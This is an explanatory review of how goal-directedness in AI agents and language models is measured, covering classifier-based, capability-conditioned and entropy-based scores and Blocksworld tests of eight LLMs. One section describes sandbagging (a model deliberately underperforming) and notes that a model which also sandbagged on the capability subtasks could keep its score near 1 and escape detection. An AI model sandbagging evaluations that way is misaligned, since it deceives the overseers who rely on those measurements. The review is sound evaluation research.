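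Dividing the last column by the γ = 0.9 column gives the ratio of USS to URS for this extreme case. It is 0.74 for each "go to" policy, 1.29 for "always switch" and 4.3 for "always stay". "Always stay" scores highest because rewards can be negative. When the only reward is a penalty for moving from A to B, never moving is optimal. Few dense reward functions make "always stay" optimal, so even a modest probability under USS produces a large ratio.

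Xu and Rivera's experiments use more rewards than this, but the example shows that a policy can have a high ratio of USS to URS without pursuing anything far-sightedly. Allowing only positive rewards would fix this case, because "always stay" would then have a probability of 0.

### Random environments

The first experiment used 10,000 randomly generated MDPs with ten states, four actions and a discount of 0.9. All transitions were deterministic, and every state had a self-loop, an action that leaves the agent where it is. For half the MDPs, the experimenters gave random rewards to some transitions and computed an optimal policy. For the other half, they picked a policy at random. Classifiers then had to tell the two kinds of policy apart without access to the rewards.

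The experimenters tried logistic regression and a small neural network, and gave them three descriptions of each policy. The first was the complete policy together with the environment's transitions. The second was how many steps the policy takes to enter a loop from each starting state, and how long that loop is. The third covered the self-loops the policy takes and the number of states directly reachable from those it visits.

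Self-loops were the most useful feature, followed by the number of reachable states and then the distance to a loop. Optimised policies tended to have fewer self-loops and more reachable states. Combining features improved accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and the neural network did not do significantly better than logistic regression.

Xu and Rivera connect these results with work by Alexander Turner and others, who showed that optimal policies in many environments tend to keep their options open, which they call power-seeking. Xu and Rivera take the match as evidence that the measure captures something relevant to dangerous agents. But they chose the features because Turner's work had linked them to optimal policies. The experiment confirms that link for random rewards but doesn't show whether these features make a policy goal-directed. Self-loops are especially ambiguous, because an agent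 may take one after reaching its destination or because it never set out.

Using features also changes what the classifier estimates. The formula for G uses the probability of URS given the whole policy. A classifier that is given only the number of self-loops can at best estimate the ratio for an average policy with that number, so it gives the same score to any two policies with equally many self-loops, even if they differ in other ways.

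Xu and Rivera conclude from the neural network's performance that they need a better architecture. But some of its errors may be unavoidable, because the same policy can come from either source. In the two-room world with transition rewards and a discount of 0.9, the best possible classifier attributes every policy except "always stay" to URS, and is right only 61% of the time.

Attempts to distinguish USS from URS failed. Xu, Ngo and Soto compared each method with UPS and got approximately equal results. The "sparse" reward functions in these attempts could reward any number of transitions, from one to all of them, so on average they rewarded about half.

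The environments also had to have the right structure. When the experimenters made the transitions random and drew 10,000 reward functions for an environment, the most common optimal policy appeared only one to three times. They concluded that optimal policies were spread roughly uniformly, which would make them hard to distinguish from random ones. However, if these environments also had a million possible policies, this test would miss quite large differences, because even a policy with a ratio of 10 would appear on average only about 0.1 times in 10,000 draws.

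### A taxi

The second experiment used Taxi, a standard reinforcement learning environment with 500 states and six actions. The taxi must pick up a passenger and deliver them to the right place. It gets +20 for a delivery, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off and −1 for any other step. To generate reference policies, the experimenters trained 50 agents on random sparse rewards and 50 on random dense rewards. They trained graph neural networks, which take account of how states connect, to tell the two groups apart. This time they assigned the rewards to states, so the prior over goals differed from the one in the random environments.

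In a first version of the experiment, the sparse goals rewarded only the states that end an episode, and each reference agent trained for 1,000 episodes. The classifiers rated agents trained on the ordinary Taxi reward as sparse up to about 10,000 episodes of training, after which the rating declined. Longer training should make an agent better at delivering passengers, so a decline in its measured goal-directedness is a bad sign. The experimenters inferred that the classifier didn't generalise to agents with much more training than its examples. If so, evaluating a large model might require nearly as much computing power as training it.

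Xu and Rivera's later version placed the sparse rewards on a random 1% of states and trained each reference agent for 10,000 episodes. The classifiers separated the two groups well, but they now rated the ordinary Taxi agents as dense. Once these agents had trained for more than about ten episodes, their rating for a sparse goal stayed near zero. Xu and Rivera point out that the taxi can earn its large reward only once per episode, whereas an agent with random rewards on states can collect them repeatedly by going round a loop. An agent rewarded for reaching a final state also collects that reward only once, which may explain why the first version gave the opposite result. Raising the share of rewarded states from 1% to 10% in the sparse condition moved the ratings of all the test policies much closer to the sparse end.

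Other tests suggest that the classifiers had learned to rate policies with little regard to where the actions took the taxi. The experimenters damaged some of the Taxi policies by changing 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have lowered the ratings, but they stayed roughly the same. The experimenters also swapped the actions in pairs, which in Taxi's numbering exchanges north with south, east with west, and picking up with dropping off. The swapped policies got the same ratings too, although they sent the taxi the wrong way with every move.

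Xu and Rivera suspect that the score depended mostly on how often the policy stays in the same state, in which case both changes could leave it unchanged. In a further test that fits this explanation, they replaced about half of the actions that kept the taxi in place with actions that moved it, and the classifiers rated the altered policies as more likely than the originals to come from URS. Xu and Rivera call the generalisation tests inconclusive, but the result with the damaged policies is close to direct evidence that the score doesn't track success at any goal.

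### Sparse and dense losses in a language model

The last experiment was an attempt to extend the distinction to language models. Xu and Rivera speculate that a dense training signal could produce a capable system that isn't goal-directed. Pre-training gives a very dense signal because the model learns to predict every token (a word or part of a word) of a text, whereas reinforcement learning often gives a single reward at the end.

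The experimenters fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained some copies with a dense loss, computed on all the tokens in each solution, and others with a sparser loss, computed on only one or ten random tokens. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the models by their activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, and tested it on copies fine-tuned on different problems, from Orca-Math. The classifier rated the one-token models as the most sparse, the ten-token models next and the dense models last, with an accuracy above 70% for the dense loss.

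This shows that the type of loss leaves traces that carry over from one dataset to another. The connection with goals is much weaker, because the one-token models had essentially the same objective as the dense models, with a noisier estimate of it. If every token is equally likely to be chosen, the expected loss on one random token equals the average loss over all of them. In Taxi, by contrast, a sparse reward function defines a different goal. The classifier may have detected the noise, or how far training had progressed, and either would produce the same ordering of the three kinds of model.

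The experimenters also tested a model trained by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The classifier identified it as sparse about 66% of the time. The experimenters count this method as sparse because it updates the model once per sequence of text, although the update depends on every token in both answers. They describe the result as tentative and acknowledge that their classifiers may be detecting features of fine-tuning in general. They didn't test the classifiers on other types of model.

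Rajcic and Søgaard ran a related test. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained probes to identify the task from a network's weights. The probes did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that goals leave no fixed signature, because many different sets of weights can implement the same goal. Their experiment differs too much from Xu and Rivera's to refute that result, since the probes used weights instead of activations and predicted which task a network had learned, not what kind of loss had trained it. The weights also determine everything the network does, so the probes may have failed only because simple probes can't extract the task from a thousand examples.

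*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites Xu and Rivera's measure but instead compares an agent with the optimal policy for a goal that the experimenters choose. One of its tests shows how a second candidate goal can help. The agent, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square on a grid that also contained a key with no use. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Interpreting the 75% requires knowing how often a random wrong move would go towards the key, which depends on the layout. But the design avoids a weakness of random reward functions, because the experimenters name the second goal in advance and can move the key to see whether the agent's wrong moves still go towards it.

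## Comparing with the best the system could do

A system may perform poorly because it can't do better, or because it could have done better and didn't. For a known goal, MEG can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on expected utility. Shimi's focus was meant to distinguish them, but it relied on a collection of partly trained policies, and that collection was hard to define. Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea, Rohin Shah and colleagues take a more direct approach in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They test what a system can do, then compare its performance with the best those abilities would allow.

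One definition of goal-directedness is the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". By this definition, a chess grandmaster who barely looks at the board isn't fully goal-directed, even if she wins.

### The formula

Let R be the return on a task, π the system's policy, π₀ the uniform policy, and Π_c the set of policies with the same relevant capabilities c as the system. Capability-conditioned goal-directedness is

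GD(π, c, R) = ( E[R_π] − E[R_π₀] ) / ( max over π′ in Π_c of E[R_π′] − E[R_π₀] ).

The numerator is how far the system gets above random performance, and the denominator is how far it could have got.

In this invented example, a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Towers built at random average 15 cm, and the model's towers average 17 cm. The model could reach 18 cm with its capabilities, and a perfect builder would reach 19 cm. The model's GD is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 0.67. With the perfect builder as the upper reference, the score would be (17 − 15)/(19 − 15) = 0.5. The table gives both scores for other average heights.

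| Average tower | Compared with the model's own best (18 cm) | Compared with a perfect builder (19 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cm | −0.33 | −0.25 |
| 15 cm | 0 | 0 |
| 17 cm | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 18 cm | 1 | 0.75 |
| 19 cm | 1.33 | 1 |

A GD of 1 means that the model uses its capabilities fully, 0 means that it performs no better than random, and a negative score means that it performs worse than random. A score above 1 should be impossible, because a model can't do better than its capabilities allow, so Everitt and colleagues treat such a score as a sign that the tester has misjudged those capabilities.

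If a second model also builds 17 cm towers but its capabilities would allow only 17 cm, its GD is 1, while the first model's is 0.67. MEG would give both models the same score.

### Estimating the upper reference

The best policy available to a language model is not known, so the experimenters estimate its return. They choose tasks that break down into subtasks, test the model on each subtask separately, and simulate how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each subtask as well as it did in the separate tests.

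Their simplest task, Information Gathering, asks the model to build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The prompt explains that readings may be noisy and that repeated measurements help. The calculation runs as follows:

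1. Run the model on the whole task and record the block heights and the towers it builds.
2. In a separate task, Height Estimation, ask the model to work out the height of one block, and record the errors in its answers.
3. Pick one of the recorded runs of the whole task. Add a randomly chosen error from Height Estimation to the true height of each block, which gives a set of simulated estimates.
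4. Find the two blocks with the highest estimates. The sum of their true heights is the return for full use of the model's capabilities.
5. Pick two blocks at random. The sum of their heights is the baseline return.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times (the experimenters used 10,000 simulations), average the returns and put the averages into the formula.

For example, suppose the blocks are 10, 8 and 7 cm and the sampled errors are −0.3, −0.7 and +0.6. The estimates are then 9.7, 7.3 and 7.6, so the simulated builder stacks the 10 cm and 7 cm blocks and gets 17 cm, 1 cm less than the best possible tower. A model that makes such errors when it tries its best shouldn't lose points for the missing centimetre.

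In *GDM paper*, a forum discussion of this work, one comment asked how the simulation could work when Information Gathering seems to have only one subtask. The simulation applies that subtask once per block and assumes that everything else goes perfectly. The simulated builder never misreads its own list of estimates or drops a block, so a model that is bad at those things gets a lower GD even when it is doing its best.

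### How much carelessness costs

The same three blocks can show how strongly GD responds to skimped measurements. Suppose a model averages five readings of a block when measuring is its only job, but takes one reading per block when it has to build a tower. With single readings, it will wrongly prefer the 7 cm block to the 8 cm block about 17% of the time, and its towers will average 17.81 cm. With five readings per block, it would make this mistake less than 2% of the time, and its towers would average 17.98 cm. Random towers average 16.67 cm. The model's GD is therefore about 0.87, although it took only a fifth as many readings per block as it does when measuring is its only job.

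A single reading is usually enough to tell a tall block from a short one, and confusing two blocks of similar height makes little difference to the result. A system can therefore put in much less effort and still have a GD of 0.87. To score much lower on these blocks, it would have to do something worse than taking too few readings, such as leaving a block unmeasured.

The scale also covers a small range of heights. With three blocks of random height, a perfect builder averages 16.25 cm and random stacking averages 15 cm, so 0 and 1 are at most 1.25 cm apart. With five blocks, they are at most 2.5 cm apart. The gap is even smaller for a model with poor measuring ability, and a sampling error of a few millimetres can change its score a lot.

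### The experiments

Information Gathering is one of four tasks in Blocksworld, a simulated table with blocks that the model moves by typing commands. In the other three, the model must use all the blocks to build two towers of roughly equal height, making the lower tower as tall as possible. Three blocks can be split into two towers in 3 ways, four blocks in 7 and five blocks in 15.

| Task | What the model has to do | Subtasks that set the upper reference |
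|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimate a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, state the best way to split the blocks | List possible splits; work out the lower tower's height; pick the best from a list |
| Plan and Execute | Given the heights, choose a split and build it | The three from Cognitive Effort; build a given split |
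| Combined | Measure the blocks, choose a split and build it | All five |

In the two building tasks that require a split, 20% of the model's actions are replaced with random ones, and 20% of the replies it gets contain an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

The eight models were Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In March and April 2025, the experimenters ran each model on 30 random seeds for every task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks. They also tried reasoning models but couldn't compare them systematically, because these models often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

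Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. No model reached full goal-directedness on Information Gathering or the Combined task, although these two models came close enough that the experimenters couldn't rule it out. Several models were fully goal-directed on Cognitive Effort. On Plan and Execute, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash again scored very high, even though neither solved the task perfectly.

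GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o show most clearly how GD differs from performance. Both were nearly perfect at building a split they were given, which raised their simulated return on Plan and Execute. Their actual return on that task was no better than the other models', so their GD was lower.

The paper plots these scores as bars without printing the values. Thomas Kwa, in *GDM paper*, put Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. He concluded that the measure was mostly saturated, meaning later models would have little room to score higher. Everitt and colleagues stress instead that most models fall short on tasks with at most five blocks. Both descriptions fit the scores, but Kwa's matters more for tracking progress, since two models at 0.97 and 0.99 would be hard to separate with 30 seeds. Nobody appears to have published GD scores for newer models.

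The scores also leave out some failures. The experimenters excluded runs that a model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100, and dropped a model from any task it had failed to understand. Exclusion makes sense if the model was confused, but a model that wanders off and never finishes may also be failing to pursue the goal. Unfinished runs were more common among the smaller models, so excluding those runs probably inflates the smaller models' scores.

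### Signs of effort

The number of measurements is the clearest evidence of unused ability. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure each several times, and then continued without doing so. Its towers were worse than they could have been, although it was plainly able to take more measurements.

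Fewer readings aren't always a sign of slacking, though. In a run of Information Gathering with four blocks, the same model measured each block once, saw that two looked taller, and measured only those two again. It built the best possible tower with ten readings, four for each of the taller-looking blocks and one for each of the others. That is an average of only 2.5 per block, but measuring the short blocks again would not have improved the tower. GD handles this case better than a count of readings because it scores the tower. It can exceed 1 here because the simulated builder measures every block with equal care, and a model that compares blocks as it measures can do better.

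Two other tests were meant to check that GD measures something general. In the Falling Tower task, the model has to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapses at a preset height, and the model can then stop or start again. In one published run, a version of GPT-4 stopped after its tower fell at five blocks, citing strong winds. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost a tower of 11 blocks, started over and finished all 15. The models' willingness to rebuild matched their GD ranking except for the Gemini models. Three of the eight models are Geminis, so the agreement rests on only five.

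The other test counted readings in Height Estimation itself, much as psychological experiments record how long people persist as the benefit of continuing shrinks. The median number of readings matched GD except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The experimenters used medians because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command, which raises the count without showing persistence.

The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which the paper takes to suggest that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But the tasks overlap a great deal, since the Combined task reuses the subtasks of the other three and all four take place on the same table. Differences in how well the models handle multi-step tasks in general would also produce a stable order.

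### Encouragement and discouragement

If models hold back effort, encouraging them should help. On Information Gathering, the experimenters either told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "Really go for it" or told it that its answer didn't matter, so it had no reason to bother. Encouragement raised performance and discouragement lowered it, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the paper reports, performance stayed far below what the model's capabilities would allow. This seems to conflict with its statement that Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to full goal-directedness on the same task. Averaging over three, four and five blocks may have hidden a larger gap at five.

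*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such prompts on five models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, across programming, writing and reasoning tasks. Another language model graded the answers. The discouraging prompts reduced effort, quality and length in every model. The encouraging prompts, including one or more that promised a $1,000 reward, helped in some cases but had no consistent effect.

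The asymmetry is some evidence against the idea that models hold back effort that encouragement could draw out. The models may already have been close to their best on many of these tasks, or encouragement may be a poor way to get more effort from a language model. The drop after discouragement shows that performance can change while ability stays the same, which GD requires. But a prompt that says "there is no point in trying hard" is close to an instruction not to try. A model that follows it may be pursuing the goal it was given, which is no longer to do the task well.

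### Is combining the parts an ability of its own?

GD treats the gap between simulated and actual return as a lack of goal pursuit, which is right only if a model that can do each part of a task can also do the whole task. There is a good deal of evidence against this assumption for language models.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the compositionality gap as the share of examples in which a model gets both steps right separately but the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues found this gap in GPT-3 models in 2022, using questions that require two facts, and the 2025 paper confirmed it in newer models. *AgentCoMa* (2025) tested models on everyday problems that combine a common-sense step with an arithmetic step. On average, models got both steps right separately 80% of the time but solved the combined problem 51% of the time. The gap was as large for reasoning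 models as for others. Non-experts solved the combined problems about as often as they got both steps right separately.

If a random answer is almost never right, a model that used its abilities fully should score 80%, so applying the GD formula to those averages gives 51/80, or 0.64. A GD this low would imply that the model isn't trying very hard. An inability to combine the steps seems the more natural explanation, because the problems are short and it is difficult to see what a model would gain by giving up halfway.

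*STaD* (2026) separates such failures further by giving models partial help with a problem. Some models couldn't do the basic steps, some could do them but struggled when several had to work together, and some seemed able to do every step alone but failed to apply those skills in context. The capability tests in Blocksworld would catch the basic failures, and GD would count the rest as a lack of goal-directedness. A review of agent failures, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), finds that handling individual tool calls or planning constraints well doesn't reliably lead to success on the whole task, and suggests this may be partly because agents have limited ability to notice and undo early mistakes.

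A run of Plan and Execute shows how hard it can be to draw this distinction. The blocks were 8.86, 5.10 and 8.17 cm high, and the model correctly decided to leave the tallest alone and stack the other two. A random disturbance then made it pick up the wrong block. It put that block down, picked up the tallest, and stacked it on the 8.17 cm block, contrary to its plan. After more disturbances and an encyclopedia passage about language models, it declared the task complete. The lower tower was 5.10 cm high, the worst of the three possible results. The model may have been careless, or it may have been unable to retain a plan through interruptions. The separate building test has the same interruptions, but its prompt states which towers to build, so the model doesn't have to remember a choice it made itself.

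Everitt and colleagues recognise that the model must understand how the parts fit together. They inspected the logs and found that the models almost always had the right idea, but in the three tasks with two towers, all of them needed a hint that their first split might not be the best. The final prompt therefore said that the problem effectively requires checking every possible split. A model that needs this reminder has either missed something about the task or been unwilling to look further. The experimenters raised performance by including the reminder, but did not find out which explanation was correct.

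They also checked whether the drop came from the length of the conversation, since models often do worse with more text. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks in a single conversation, asking for the height of each block in turn and then for the towers. The models generally performed better this way than when they had to manage the whole task, so length alone doesn't explain the drop, apart from some cases with Gemini 1.5 Flash. However, this procedure also relieves the model of deciding what to do next and when to stop measuring, which would help a model that can't organise a task as much as one that doesn't try to.

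If "combining the parts" is added to the list of capabilities, it would be better to test it with a second task that combines the parts in the same way but needs very little effort. If the main task is the only test, the upper reference becomes the model's actual performance, and every model that beats random gets a GD of 1. In Blocksworld, for instance, the experimenters could make the readings exact, so that one per block is enough. If a model then builds the right towers, it can combine measuring with building, and its failure with noisy readings is better evidence that it didn't use capabilities it had.

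### Does the model do its best on the subtasks?

The upper reference also assumes that a model makes full use of its abilities when it works on a subtask alone. If it doesn't, the reference is too low and GD is too high. Suppose two models each take one reading per block when building towers from the 10, 8 and 7 cm blocks. When measuring is their only job, one takes five readings per block and the other still takes one. The first has a GD of 0.87 and the second has a GD of 1, though they build towers in the same way.

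Height Estimation is especially prone to this problem because the experimenters also treat the number of readings as a sign of goal-directedness. If taking more readings shows more persistence, then models that take fewer are holding back, and their errors make them look less capable than they are. In the published runs, models typically stopped after three to five readings, although the prompt set no limit. A model that can average five readings could also average twenty, which would halve its error.

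Models may also give this subtask less than their full effort. Nahum and colleagues asked models to rate their motivation for tasks from 0 to 100, and found low ratings for repetitive ones such as counting to a billion. Measuring the same block again and again is similarly repetitive. The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with another model's assessment of the effort in the answers. This is weak support, because any model, however motivated, would give a poor answer to a task like counting to a billion.

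Everitt and colleagues assume only that a short subtask demands less goal-directedness than a long task. They argue that the results support this assumption, because otherwise the models would be fully goal-directed or the length of the conversation would explain the drop in performance. Their argument shows that the models lose some performance between the subtasks and the whole task, but not that they used their full capability on the subtasks.

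Violations of the two assumptions bias GD in opposite directions. GD is too low if the model can't combine the parts, and too high if it doesn't use its full ability on the parts. Without further tests, a score of 0.8 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on how fully a model uses its abilities.

### Goals the prompt doesn't mention

GD concerns only the goal in the prompt, but developers also train models to be helpful and harmless, and perhaps to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that takes one reading and moves on may be sensibly trading accuracy for brevity, much as people weigh a task against the energy it takes. Its GD for building towers is then below 1 even if it pursues all these goals together as well as it can.

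This matters for one use Kwa suggested, which is to treat a sudden fall in GD on an evaluation as a possible warning of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. If the model sandbags only on the main task, the gap between its performance on the subtasks and on the main task will reveal it. If it also sandbags on the subtasks, the upper reference falls along with its performance, and GD can stay near 1. A tester would then need evidence of capability that the model couldn't suppress, such as results from before it had any reason to hide its abilities.

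## What counts as acting without a goal

MEG, the rank measures and GD all use random behaviour to represent having no goal. MEG is the gain over the uniform policy's predictions, and GD is the gain over the uniform policy's return. A rank measure counts how many randomly drawn policies do at least as well as the one being measured. The world of two rooms is small enough to compute all three scores for every deterministic policy.

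### Four policies in two rooms

An agent starts in room A or room B with equal probability and takes T steps. At each step it stays or switches rooms, and it receives a utility of 1 if it ends the step in A. In the table, GD assumes that the agent can go to A, so the best return within its capabilities is T. The rank measure gives the four policies equal weight.

| Policy | Average return | MEG (nats) | GD | Rank (bits) |
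|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | T | T ln 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Go to B | 0 | T ln 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Always stay | T/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Always switch | T/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |

"Go to B" gets the highest possible MEG and the lowest possible GD because its return is as far below the random return as it can be. MEG does not depend on the direction of the difference, as with the mouse that always runs from the cheese. (The sampling ratio of URS to UPS, with rewards on rooms, also gives the two "go to" policies the same high score, though not for any particular goal.) Rank depends only on how many policies do at least as well, and all four do at least as well as "go to B", so the policy's rank score is 0.

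"Always stay" and "always switch" earn T/2, the same as the uniform policy, so their MEG and GD are 0. Each has a rank of 0.42 bits because three of the four policies do at least as well, and −log₂(3/4) = 0.42. The worst policy has a rank of 0. A policy drawn at random from the four has an average rank of 0.71 bits, so a small positive rank is not evidence of a goal.

The scores also grow differently with time. Over 100 steps, the MEG of "go to A" is 69 nats, or 100 bits, while its rank is still 2 bits. This is because the uniform policy picks a new random action at every step, whereas a policy drawn from the four has one fixed action for each room. If the draw could include policies that follow a different rule at each step, only one in 2^(T+1) would match "go to A" over T steps, because it would have to match in both rooms on the first step and in room A on each later step. The rank over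 100 steps would then be 101 bits, close to the MEG.

If the agent always starts in A, however, "always stay" earns T and gets the maximum MEG of T ln 2 and a GD of 1. It also ties with "go to A" on rank, at 1 bit each. The two policies behave identically because neither ever visits the room where they differ. A stone left in room A would get the same scores. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the reverse problem, in which two almost identical policies act differently in the starting state, end up in different parts of the environment, and get very different scores. An evaluator can distinguish the stone from an agent that goes to A by varying the starting room, but only if she anticipates the problem.

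### Goals that random behaviour reaches easily

Adam Shimi tried to remove unearned credit of this kind in *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, which develops his idea of focus. A goal is again a set of states, but the set can now differ between environments. For every environment and every starting state from which the goal is reachable, Shimi scores the system 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, then subtracts a number for how trivial the goal is. He averages these differences to measure how well the system's pursuit of the goal generalises.

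Shimi treats a goal as more trivial the sooner random behaviour would reach it. He puts all the probability on the starting state, runs the uniform policy, and finds the first step at which more than a chosen share of the probability lies on goal states. He uses a time rather than the chance of ever arriving because a random walk in a small environment often reaches every goal eventually, so that chance would be 1 for easy and hard goals alike.

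An agent that starts in A is already in a goal state at step 0, so under this correction "always stay" should score low for the goal of being in A. The correction also addresses a problem in Shimi's earlier version, where every policy had maximal focus on the goal that contains every state.

He did not know how to choose the share of probability, and the choice affects how much harder one goal appears than another. Suppose a mouse picks one of four exits at random, and a wrong exit leads back to the start. If one exit has cheese, the mouse needs 3 tries for its chance of success to exceed 50%, and 9 tries for it to exceed 90%. If two exits have cheese, it needs 2 and 4 tries. The harder goal therefore takes 1.5 times as many tries as the easier one at the 50% threshold, and 2.25 times as many at the 90% threshold.

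A commenter on the post objected to this whole approach, arguing that if several non-equivalent formulas all seem plausible, we haven't yet understood the concept, and each formula is only a proxy for it. The commenter's example was another of Shimi's formulas, which measures how far the system's actions fall short of the best action, as a fraction of the best action's value. If the best action has a value of 10 and the chosen one 8, the shortfall is 0.2. Adding 90 to every value leaves the preferences unchanged but reduces the shortfall to 0.02. Shimi agreed with the criticism after a private conversation.

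MEG passes that test, since adding a constant to the utilities doesn't change it. But it does depend on how the observer lists the available actions, which is also an arbitrary choice.

### Splitting one action into two

The mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8 has a MEG of 0.19 when its two actions are "towards" and "away". Suppose the observer instead distinguishes walking away from running away, although both have the same result. There are now three actions, and the uniform policy finds the cheese only a third of the time. The maximum entropy policy with the mouse's success rate gives "towards" a probability of 0.8 and each way of leaving 0.1. Its average surprise is

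−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.1 = 0.639,

while the uniform policy's is ln 3 = 1.099. The mouse's MEG rises to 0.46, whether it walks or runs when it leaves.

If the observer splits "towards" instead, the maximum entropy policy gives each way of approaching a probability of 0.4 and "away" 0.2. Its average surprise is 1.055, and the MEG falls to 0.04. The table adds a finer split and the mouse's GD, assuming the mouse could get the cheese every time.

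| Actions listed | Random success rate | MEG (nats) | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One towards, one away | 1/2 | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| One towards, two away | 1/3 | 0.46 | 0.7 |
| Two towards, one away | 2/3 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Four towards, one away | 4/5 | 0 | 0 |

The mouse behaves the same way in every row, and only the random success rate changes. With four ways of approaching the cheese, that rate reaches 0.8, which makes the mouse indistinguishable from a random one. Ranking policies with equal weights has the same weakness. If a mouse never misses and chooses separately for each side the cheese may be on, its rank is 2 bits in the first row, 3.17 in the second and 1.17 in the third.

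MacDermott and colleagues note that their score may depend on how finely one describes the decisions. Merging actions that have the same effect would rarely solve this, because few real actions have exactly the same effect. Running gets the mouse there sooner than walking but uses more energy, so someone has to decide which differences count. Continuous actions raise a similar problem. If a vehicle's speed is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10 metres per second, it exceeds 5 half the time, but if its kinetic energy is uniformly distributed over the corresponding range, its speed exceeds 5 three quarters of the time.

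In practice, experimenters choose a level of description at which random behaviour looks sensible. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* treats the agent's moves on the grid as its actions, and estimates the agent's policy from how often it makes each move on a given grid. The policy doesn't include the text that the model writes before each move.

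*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* defines GD using a baseline policy that chooses actions uniformly at random, but its simulations use random finished results, either the stack of two random blocks described earlier or, in the other tasks, a random split into two towers. An agent that issued random commands would do worse than this, because it would sometimes stop before it had built anything. Drawing from finished towers therefore sets a more demanding baseline, since a model gets no credit for merely completing the task. The definition does not specify which of these baselines to use.

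### Doing nothing

Another drawback of random behaviour is that its value depends on how much damage random actions can do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) discuss this problem for a different purpose in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They need reference values to define when an AI system's performance is catastrophic and not merely poor.

Marklund and colleagues reject random action as a reference because its value can vary so much between environments. Their main example is Minecraft, a computer game in which players build structures out of blocks. A player that acts at random would hardly affect a city that someone else had built, so the value is only slightly lower than it would be without that player. In other environments, random actions could change everything and produce a very bad outcome.

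The same variation affects GD. Suppose a greenhouse yields 100 kg of tomatoes if its robot gardener stands idle, and 110 kg if the robot gives it the best possible care. If the robot controls only the blinds, random actions might reduce the yield to 98 kg, and the idle robot's GD is (100 − 98)/(110 − 98) = 0.17. If the robot also controls the weedkiller, random actions might reduce the yield to 10 kg, and the same idle robot's GD is (100 − 10)/(110 − 10) = 0.9.

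With inaction as the null policy, the idle robot scores 0 in both greenhouses, and a robot that raises the yield to 105 kg scores 0.5 in both. This choice seems a clear improvement for agents that look after something already in good condition. It also removes the stone's perfect score. If the agent starts in room A, doing nothing earns the best possible return, so both the numerator and the denominator of GD are 0 for "always stay". The score is therefore undefined, which is reasonable because the task gives the agent no chance to show a goal.

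Inaction also has weaknesses as a reference policy. A cat that waits motionless beside a mousehole is pursuing a goal by doing nothing, but it gets no credit when compared with inaction. For many systems, it also isn't clear what doing nothing means. Marklund and colleagues define their "baseline value" as the value when nobody deploys the agent and the people around it carry on as before. In the greenhouse, a human gardener might then do the work, and the yield would be higher than with an idle robot. They mention a similar proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, whose reference is an agent that hands every decision to a human.

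MEG can't use inaction as its reference policy without some modification. A null policy that always stays put gives every other action a probability of zero, so a single move has infinite surprisal under that policy. The observer could avoid this by letting the null policy move occasionally, but then the score would depend on how often it moves.

### Simple behaviour

Under a simplicity-weighted distribution, doing nothing is one of several simple behaviors. In the two rooms, suppose a rule that always gives the same action has three times the weight of a rule that depends on the room. If the actions are "stay" and "switch", then "always stay" and "always switch" have a weight of 3/8 each, and the two "go to" policies have 1/8 each. If we instead name the actions by where they lead, "enter A" and "enter B", the "go to" policies become the constant ones and the weights are reversed. The table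 gives the resulting ranks in bits.

| Policy | Equal weights | Actions "stay" and "switch" | Actions "enter A" and "enter B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 2 | 3 | 1.42 |
| Always stay, or always switch (each) | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Go to B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Renaming the actions doesn't change the equal weights, but it more than halves the score of "go to A" under the simplicity weights. The simplicity weights depend on the choice of programming language, as Kosoy's measure does, and in a world this small that choice affects the score as much as the policy does.

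Shimi's *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics* takes a related approach, but uses one simple program instead of a weighted collection. He looks for the program below a length limit that predicts the largest share of the system's actions, and compares how well it and the goal predict them. The limit plays the same role as the weights. If it is too high, the program can include a planner, and if it is too low, hardly any mechanical explanation qualifies.

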